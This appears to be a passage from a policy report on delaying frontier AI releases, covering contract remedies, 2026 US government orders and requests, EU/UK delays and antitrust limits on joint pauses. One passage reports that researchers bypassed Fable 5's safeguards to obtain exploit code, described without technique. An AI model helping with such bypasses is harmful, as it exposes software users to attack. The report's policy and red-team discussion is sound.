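Finally, the contract should say who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In the example based on METR's assessment, if the partner had had to prove that progress had doubled, Anthropic could probably have kept using the model. If Anthropic had had to prove that progress had not doubled, it would probably have had to stop.

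### What happens after a breach

| Remedy | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A court orders the developer not to release the model, or to withdraw it | May come too late |
| Agreed damages | The developer pays a sum set in the contract | The developer may be unable to pay |
| Escrow | The developer loses a fee that an independent party is holding | The fee may be less than the gain from a breach |
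| Forfeitable bond | The developer loses its own deposit | Ties up money during the agreement |
| Loss of future access | The party that broke the agreement loses later models or business | Weak if there is a good substitute |

If a contract sets damages in advance, the parties don't have to calculate their losses after a breach. English and American courts may refuse to enforce a sum that works mainly as a punishment, so the parties can't set it as high as they like. A start-up with $50 million in the bank also can't pay damages of $1 billion, even if it agreed to them.

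Escrow avoids the second problem, but only up to the amount of the fee. In the code-auditing example, the start-up could earn $200 million a year and was offered $150 million to wait. If it learned soon after signing that no substitute was likely that year, it could gain about $50 million by giving up the fee and releasing its tool. A bond of more than $50 million, on top of the fee, would remove that temptation.

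The bond has to be larger if a breach is hard to detect. Suppose a developer could gain $60 million by secretly selling access, with a 30% chance of getting caught. The breach would be unprofitable on average only if the developer risked losing more than $200 million. If better logs raised the chance of detection to 80%, a bond of just over $75 million would be enough. If tying up money costs 10% a year, the smaller bond would save the developer about $12.5 million a year, which could pay for the logs.

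A large bond also gives the partner a reason to allege breaches that never happened if it would receive the money. The parties could reduce this temptation by sending a forfeited bond to a fund for defenders instead.

The threat of losing future access requires no setup and can be used against partners as well as developers. Patell and Guest discuss the general method of using future benefits as collateral for a promise. The threat's strength depends on how long those benefits will last. If access is worth $10 million a year to a partner that discounts future money at 10% a year, losing it forever costs the partner $100 million. If a substitute takes a year to arrive on average, the loss is only about $9 million, and the partner may decide to break the agreement.

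None of these remedies can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Damages may compensate the partner that signed the contract, but if criminals later use the model to attack a hospital, the hospital would probably get nothing because it isn't a party to the contract. A breach through hosted access is easier to limit because the developer can close the unauthorised accounts, although customers keep any output they have already received.

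An injunction can prevent publication only if the other party learns of the plan in time. Limiting a data centre's outgoing bandwidth could provide that time. At 10 gigabits per second, copying one terabyte of model weights would take about 13 minutes. At one megabyte per second, the copy would take more than 11 days, and the connection could still carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text per second to customers.

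The parties could also require two organisations to approve any export of the weights. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that make it difficult or impossible for a country to break a promise, rather than only penalising it for doing so. For weights, such steps are more useful than a larger fine.

### Using a model without releasing it

A clause that bans only general release still lets the developer use the model privately. The start-up in the code-auditing example could keep its tool private, run it on customers' code and sell them the results. The established company would lose the sales it had paid to protect, even though no customer had used the tool directly.

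A developer can also use a withheld model to build the next one. METR's analysis implies that in the year from October 2025, Anthropic made roughly as much progress as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration at the end of that period to AI. A withholding agreement that lets only the developer use such a model could increase the developer's lead over its competitors. METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued more broadly that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk.

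The contract needs to define use as well as release. It should say whether the developer may use the model for its own research, sell the model's results or train other models on its answers. Without a rule on training, the developer could transfer the capability to a model with a different name and release that one. The contract should also cover subsidiaries and any company that later buys the developer.

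A complete ban on internal use would be too strict, because the developer has to run the model to test its safeguards. But exceptions make breaches harder to prove. A log may record that an engineer used the model but not whether it was for a safety test or for work on the model's successor.

Brinsa considers the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment. A contract could require the developer to report that date to an evaluator, or prohibit access that wide until the exclusion period ends. If only a named testing team may use the model, the evaluator can treat any recorded session by another employee as a breach without determining the session's purpose.

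## Delays requested by governments

Unlike a competitor or customer, a government may be able to impose a delay if a developer refuses to delay a model. In 2026 the US government requested several delays and ordered one. The official texts and company statements mention no payment to developers for any of them.

### The June executive order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive government systems, would decide which models the framework covered, based partly on classified tests of their hacking ability.

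A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and works with the government to choose those partners. O'Brien describes the 30 days as coming before public release, but the order puts them before the partners' early access. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If they had it for two months, the public would wait up to three.

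A rejected draft from May would have given the government 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). At Commey's baseline rates, defenders who could use the model throughout a 90-day period would have a 42% chance of finishing before attackers. The chance would be 18% for 30 days and 9% for 14. A month is therefore short for fixing software, though it may be long enough to test a model's safeguards.

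Developers can decline to share their models, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they can't opt out of the NSA's classified testing programme.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

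Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

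Lutnick gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

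That result obviously served Anthropic's interests, but it agrees with what Alex Stamos found. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's complaint was partly that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. That might explain why officials lost patience, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 was dangerous.

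The legal basis was also weak. According to Just Security, Commerce regularly sends such private letters to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China. This time it treated giving a foreigner access to a hosted model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

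Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, while his order covered foreigners from every country. Commerce's best argument is probably that access could transfer some of the technology through distillation. But export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled programs, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

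An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the list included major US firms and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5.

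Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users still had a small inconvenience after the order ended.

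### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI received a request, not an order, to slow its next model’s release. The request came out of conversations with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). Altman told his staff about the request on 24 June and discussed the release with Lutnick the same day. Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic less than two weeks earlier.

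On 26 June OpenAI opened its preview to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July.

Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the government had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

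Quartz (2026) reports that the arrangement went beyond the voluntary review because the government had a say over the customer list. The June order does provide for choosing partners jointly, but OpenAI did this before the agencies had finished the framework for it.

### An unpublished framework and US-first testing

By mid-July, the government was reportedly deciding who could join Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to CNBC, which cited two people familiar with the matter. The White House said that participation was voluntary.

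The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, and presented it to developers the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the other companies present agreed to it. The public can't read the framework. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes open models, whose weights are public. Even the companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the final text, so they essentially have to rely on memory (Axios, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

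In September the US government reportedly asked that its own agencies test new models before AISI does. AISI, a British institute, had evaluated Mythos Preview and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch.

Going second could leave AISI too little time to test a model. If a developer finishes a model six weeks before launch and US agencies take their full 30 days first, AISI has 12 days left. If AISI needs four weeks, the developer must either launch without AISI's results or delay the model for everyone. Testing in parallel would avoid this, but the United States would lose its chance to learn about a dangerous capability before other governments.

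### The request to pause cryptography research

In July Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that one significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other works on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

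Later findings worried the government more. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

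The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to the New York Times, which cited people familiar with the matter. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) presents it as an instruction rather than a request.

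In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The next day, Reuters reported that both companies and Google had paused. Google's work had almost stopped in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October, according to the summary in Faisal (2026), *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

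These accounts are compatible, because a company can restrict access to protect discoveries it has already made, pause research to prevent new ones, and announce only the restriction. It could also stop most of its research while a small team continues. A partial pause seems likely, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources.

The NSA was also considering permanent rules, according to Reuters' sources. The rules would require security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry, limit commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses in encryption, and let the NSA see significant findings first. Early access would help the NSA protect government systems. But the NSA also spies on foreign communications, so it might prefer to exploit a weakness for a while before anyone fixes it, which is a reason to give another body a say in when weaknesses are disclosed.

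It is also hard to choose an end condition for a research pause. Testers can examine a finished model's safeguards in a few weeks, but a weakness in common encryption remains dangerous until people replace that encryption, which could take years. In the meantime, researchers elsewhere might discover the same weakness.

### What each side gained

| Restriction | Form | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
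| Fable 5 | Export order | 19 days | Commerce withdrew the order after Anthropic added a safeguard |
| Mythos 5, for approved organisations | Export order | 14 days | Commerce exempted them |
| GPT-5.6 | Request | 13 days | General release after government tests |
| Cryptography research | Reported request | Since October at Anthropic and November at Google | Apparently still in place on 6 December |

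In the first three cases, the government mainly offered an end to the restriction. Neither company announced compensation for lost sales, and customers who had built products on Fable 5 bore their own losses.

When the order ended, Anthropic also made commitments to the government. It promised earlier access for government testers, faster reports of ways around its safeguards, staff for joint research, "a significant compute allocation" and work towards a common industry standard. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic did not say it made the promises in exchange for the order being lifted. But when Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June, he mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, so such promises probably helped.

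A developer may accept an unpaid delay because refusing could cost more. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day. A 13-day delay costs the developer $130 million. If it refuses, there is a chance *p* that the government will order the model offline for 30 days, costing $300 million in sales and another $100 million from customers who leave for good. Complying is cheaper on average if

400*p* > 130

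The developer should therefore comply if it thinks the chance of an order is above 32.5%. A government without the power to issue an order would have to offer the developer something worth at least $130 million.

Fast courts would also strengthen the developer's position. If a judge would lift an unlawful order within three days, before many customers left, refusing would cost the developer at most about $30 million. It would then refuse even if it were certain to receive an order. In June, Lutnick withdrew the controls when the lawsuit against Commerce was only a week old.

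No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI with an export order. After what had happened to Anthropic, they wouldn't have needed to.

### What "voluntary" means

The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission argued that the June order bars mandatory licensing. The order states only that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing requirement for new models, and elsewhere it preserves the agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days after Trump signed it, Lutnick could therefore still use export law to demand a licence from Anthropic.

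S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the Anthropic order and that the law did not require one. VandeHei also reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is accurate, the agency has been doing something close to licensing, which the June order does not authorise.

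Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form". A request is more usefully judged by whether a developer that refuses ends up worse off than if nobody had asked. A company that can decline a review and still launch on its planned date has a real choice. OpenAI may have had that choice in June, but the company had good reason to doubt that it did.

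### Written agreements and informal requests

In May the Commerce Department announced that it had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June order gives some idea of what a written agreement on early government access might contain, and OpenAI's experience shows what can happen without one.

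| | Terms outlined in the June order | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No fixed date |
| Review | NSA decides which models are covered | CAISI tested the model, and officials reportedly approved each customer |
| Confidentiality | Limits on use and disclosure, and protection for intellectual property | No terms announced |
| Appeal | None, and the order creates no enforceable rights | None announced |

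The informal request had some advantages. The two sides arranged the delay quickly, and it lasted 13 days, less than half the time the order would allow for government access alone. But OpenAI could not tell its customers when they would get the model, and no announced rule would have ended the delay if the tests had taken three months.

An agency with too few testers can prolong a delay by being slow. A written agreement could prevent this by letting the developer release the model on day 30 unless the agency objects in writing. The agreement could also require reasons for an objection and name somebody outside the agency to hear an appeal.

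Anthropic could have used such an appeal in June, since its main argument was factual. An independent panel could have run Amazon's technique on several public models within days and checked whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than they were. Such an appeal can't work if the companies can't keep a copy of the agreement, as was the case with the August framework.

### Should governments control the timing?

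A developer doesn't bear most of the damage from misuse, so it may release a model too soon. Officials may also know about planned attacks from secret intelligence that the developer doesn't have. A government can also make all developers wait, so that a cautious company doesn't lose customers to a less cautious one. Companies that agreed among themselves to wait might need an exemption from antitrust law. Anthropic objected to the order against Fable 5 but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

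OpenAI argued that government control of access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. A 13-day delay gives approved defenders little time to fix anything (about an 8% chance of finishing first, at Commey's rates), while defenders without approval get no help from the model.

Officials can also misjudge the danger, as they probably did with Fable 5. Anthropic had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people, and the government made the company withdraw it because of abilities that other models already had.

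Government requests for delay also create a risk of favouritism. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or oversight. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over the use of AI in war, and the Pentagon had designated it a national security risk. There is no direct evidence that either influenced Lutnick's order, but he didn't explain the order in detail or apply published criteria, so outsiders can't rule it out. Smaller laboratories also complain that they can't prepare for the August framework because they aren't allowed to see its rules.

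The framework excludes open models, which is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a check before publication is especially valuable for open models. If attackers can use a capable open model, delaying a closed one mostly affects ordinary customers.

Letting a government delay a dangerous model is easier to justify than the way the US government used that power in June. Testing GPT-5.6 for two weeks was a modest precaution against an uncertain risk. The order against Fable 5 did more harm and was harder to justify, and a requirement to compare the model with its substitutes might have prevented the order.

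### Delays in the EU and UK

Regulation can delay a model even when no official asks for a delay, because a company may hold the model back until it is sure it complies. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the US.

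The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The figure of 56 could be too high, because companies don't always explain their decisions fully and may find it more comfortable to blame a regulator than to admit that a product isn't ready.

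Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. These percentages count minor and major models equally. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index, and the EU waited only once, when Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app there 71 days late. Developers in the EU could use it through the API immediately.

The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026.

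In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or UK. The researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Their measure compares Europe with the United States, so it would miss the clearest example, Fable 5, which became unavailable in both on the same day.

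## Agreements between competitors and antitrust law

AI developers that agree with one another to delay AI capabilities may be breaking the law, even if they do it for safety, although a government can order them all to wait. In the United States, the main obstacle to such agreements is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business under it over an alleged agreement to slow down.

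### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", so a plaintiff has to show an agreement. If a company delays a product on its own, section 1 doesn't apply, even if the delay harms its customers.

An agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and a court can infer one from what the companies did. But similar behaviour alone is not enough to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a case against regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for doing so.

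Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits case by case. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output are among the few kinds that are illegal "per se", or automatically, and companies can't defend them as reasonable. The legal researcher Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could be illegal per se because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

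A court might not go that far. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that it ordinarily condemns limits on output automatically. But the Court weighed the limits on televised college football in that case before rejecting them, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules. AI developers would find it harder to make that argument, since they can sell models without agreeing on anything.

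The penalties are severe enough to discourage companies from testing the law. Customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses. Suppose an agreement slowed improvements to an AI service, and 10 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for six months as a result. Their total loss would be $60 million. The companies would owe $180 million, and any one of them could have to pay the full amount.

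### Four ways to arrange a delay

| Arrangement | Is there an agreement between competitors? | Likely treatment in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses alone | No | Lawful under section 1 |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor | Probably, if one developer's failed test stops the others | Uncertain |
| Developers promise one another to pause | Yes | Serious risk of automatic illegality |
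| One developer pays a competitor to wait | Yes | Probably automatic illegality, unless it settles a genuine patent dispute |

Pausing alone is legally safe for a developer but can be expensive. Suppose two developers are about to release risky models. If both release, each expects to lose $60 million from accidents and lawsuits. If both wait, each loses $30 million in sales. If only one waits, it loses $150 million as its customers leave, and the other gains $70 million. Each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and lose $60 million each, though both would have been better off if both had waited.

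Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A conditional statement like this is not an agreement unless another developer accepts it. It still carries some legal risk, because the FTC has used a different law against companies that invited competitors to collude.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is the most detailed proposal for a joint pause. Developers had begun to let outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities before release, but it was unclear what they should do if a test found one. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

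Alaga and Schuett describe four ways AI developers could coordinate a pause: they could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, use a single auditor, or be required by law to test and pause. The voluntary version raises few antitrust problems, and the legally required version largely avoids them. An agreement between developers or the use of a single auditor is harder to defend.

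Felstead considers separate contracts with a shared auditor more defensible than a direct agreement. But a failed test at one company would still reduce another company's output, and a court could treat the contracts together as an agreement among the developers. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to restrict how other cinemas showed their films. The Supreme Court found an agreement among the distributors, although it had no direct evidence of one.

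The contracts would carry less antitrust risk if each developer's obligations depended only on its own model. For example, if a test found that developer A's model helps hackers and B's does not, the auditor could require A to pause but not B. That would resemble ordinary safety certification, but A would bear all the losses from the pause and so have less reason to sign.

A formal mutual pause solves that problem but creates the greatest legal risk. To make it work, the developers would need to notify one another, verify compliance and punish cheating. Records of these steps would help a plaintiff prove that they had an agreement.

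A promise in OpenAI's charter could raise antitrust problems. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that stopping alone would be a unilateral decision, but assisting a competitor presumably requires its consent. OpenAI also promises to work out the details in individual agreements. The clause is too vague to tell when it would apply, so the legal problem is mostly theoretical for now.

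### Is safety a defence?

Developers would argue that they paused to prevent a disaster. The main precedent against this argument is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code prohibited engineers from discussing prices with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings.

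The Supreme Court rejected this argument without deciding whether cheap engineering was dangerous. It held that courts applying the rule of reason assess how an agreement affects competition, and that a defendant can't argue that competition itself is harmful. Congress had already decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court again refused to make an exception for companies and associations that say their restraints serve a social purpose other than competition.

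A pause justified only by the claim that competition makes AI unsafe would have the same weakness as the engineers' rule. A shared safety test is easier to defend because it can make competition work better. If every developer reports how often its safeguards fail on the same test, customers can compare the safeguards. Developers could also defend a narrow pause by arguing that it would increase sales in the long run, because an accident at one company would scare customers away from all of them. They would need evidence for this and would have to show that a less restrictive measure, such as publishing the test results, would not have been enough.

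Felstead sees some merit in the argument that advanced AI is different because a catastrophe could harm people who neither buy nor sell it. A court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a test and ends when the danger is fixed. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court has ruled, and even a successful defence could take years.

### Paying a competitor to wait

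*FTC v. Actavis* (2013) is the leading case on reverse payments like the ones Abbott made to Geneva. Solvay Pharmaceuticals sold AndroGel, a testosterone gel, and claimed that its patent covered generic versions. Actavis and two other companies challenged the patent. In the settlement, Actavis agreed not to sell its generic until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years, and paid the other companies a total of $72 million.

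The companies said Solvay's payments were for services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The FTC said Solvay was paying to delay competition. A lower court had ruled for the companies because the deals allowed competition to begin before the patent expired. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to three. It also refused the FTC's request to presume such deals illegal, and told courts to use the rule of reason.

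The Court told judges to compare the payment with the legal costs that settling saves and with a fair price for any real services. If the payment is much larger, the patent holder may doubt that its patent would hold up in court and may be sharing its monopoly profits with the challenger to avoid a ruling.

*Actavis* applies imperfectly to AI. The Court chose case-by-case treatment because a valid patent gives its owner a right to exclude competitors. In the code-auditing example, the established company has no such right, so if it pays the start-up $150 million to stay out of the market, a court could find the deal illegal without weighing its effects on competition.

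*Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990) is a closer precedent. Two companies that taught bar exam courses had competed in Georgia. One agreed to leave the state in return for $100 for every student the other enrolled there, plus 40% of revenue above $350 per student. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. No patent complicated the case, and the Supreme Court found the agreement illegal on its face.

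*Actavis* could apply if the established company had a genuine patent claim. If it sued the start-up for infringement, expected the case to cost $10 million, and settled by paying $150 million for a year's delay, it would need to explain the other $140 million. A trade secret claim would protect the company less than a patent claim, because trade secret law doesn't stop a competitor from developing the same technology independently.

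Antitrust treatment also depends on whether the buyer competes with the developer. A hospital software company might pay an AI developer to wait three months while the company fixes flaws in its software. If the two don't compete, a court would probably weigh the agreement's effects. A software company that also sells an AI security tool would find it harder to show that it only wanted time to write patches.

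### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

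The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

| Date in 2026 | Event | How the plaintiffs use it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Senior staff at several developers sign a statement about the pressure not to slow down alone | Coordination was taking shape |
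| 12 September | Amodei publishes an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down | Offer |
| 12 September | Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind respond favourably | Acceptance |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI won't wait for an antitrust exemption | The companies knew the risk and went ahead |
| 15 September | OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says it has worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | Confirmation |

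The plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down together. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They allege that subscribers will get less for their money because the models will improve more slowly than they would have under competition.

The statements show that the companies were discussing a slowdown, which is more than the parallel behaviour in *Twombly*, but they don't clearly show that the companies agreed to slow down. An executive can support a proposal without promising to follow it, and none of the public statements set a maximum speed, a start date or a penalty. Lehane's comment is stronger evidence of contact, but the companies could have spent those weeks discussing safety tests.

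The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the conduct was risky. That inference is weak, because a company that asks for permission may be waiting for an answer before it agrees to anything. If courts counted such requests against companies, careful companies would stop making them in public.

Proving harm may be even harder. The plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei published his essay, which left little time for a slowdown to affect anyone's subscription. Even if the alleged agreement were automatically illegal, private plaintiffs would have to show that it injured them to collect damages. They would need to estimate how good the models would have been without it. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up doesn't help them, though most of METR's data probably came from before the alleged agreement could have had much effect. To get a court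 order, the plaintiffs need to show only a threat of harm, so that part may be easier.

There is some precedent for treating slower technical progress as an antitrust problem. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They settled without admitting it, so no court decided the question. An AI safety pause would also have the opposite purpose, since the carmakers were accused of delaying a technology that reduced harm.

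The four AI companies didn't immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about *Buist*. As of early December, the press doesn't appear to have reported a formal answer from them or a ruling.

### Should Congress allow a joint slowdown?

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a much broader exemption that would let AI companies coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for safety conversations would not make it legal to agree on a pause.

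*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had secured a narrow AI antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. But in September, Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. President Trump also rejected calls for AI regulation.

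The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was also sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI, though he said this was his personal opinion. He objected to companies asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation could keep new competitors out, and an exemption could let the existing companies stop competing with one another.

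The law professors Mark Lemley and Jacob Noti-Victor argue that firms accept burdens that hurt their rivals more. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. A company earning billions will barely notice, but a start-up with a profit of $15 million will have to close. If the large company then makes an extra $50 million a year from the start-up's customers, it gains $30 million a year from the rule, even if the rule does nothing for safety.

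Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining in November, when its competitors had made no public promise to do the same. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have waited for a rule that applied to them too.

Companies can want both safety and an advantage, so it makes more sense to judge an antitrust exemption by its terms than by their motives. For example, Congress could limit the exemption to pauses that follow a failed test, end each pause after 60 days unless an official renews it, and require the companies to publish their reasons. It could also apply any testing requirement only to the most capable models, so that a start-up with a small model doesn't have to spend $20 million on tests.

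### What companies can lawfully do together

Developers already cooperate on some safety work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, funds research and has an information-sharing agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that few details of the agreement are public.

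In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust law may explain this limit. Another possible explanation is that neither company would want a rival to study its next product. But Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not working together more.

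The International Center for Law & Economics told US regulators that most of this harm is invisible, because companies abandon or shrink projects before anyone can challenge them. That may be true, but the invisibility makes the claim hard to test.

Lawyers have proposed several ways to make cooperation safer:

| Route | What it offers | Would it protect a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Case-by-case treatment of joint research, and limits on damages | No, because it excludes agreements to restrict output |
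| An exemption modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Protection for companies that exchange information about threats | Only if Congress wrote it to cover pauses |
| New guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC | A clearer idea of what the agencies will challenge | Partly, but others could still sue |
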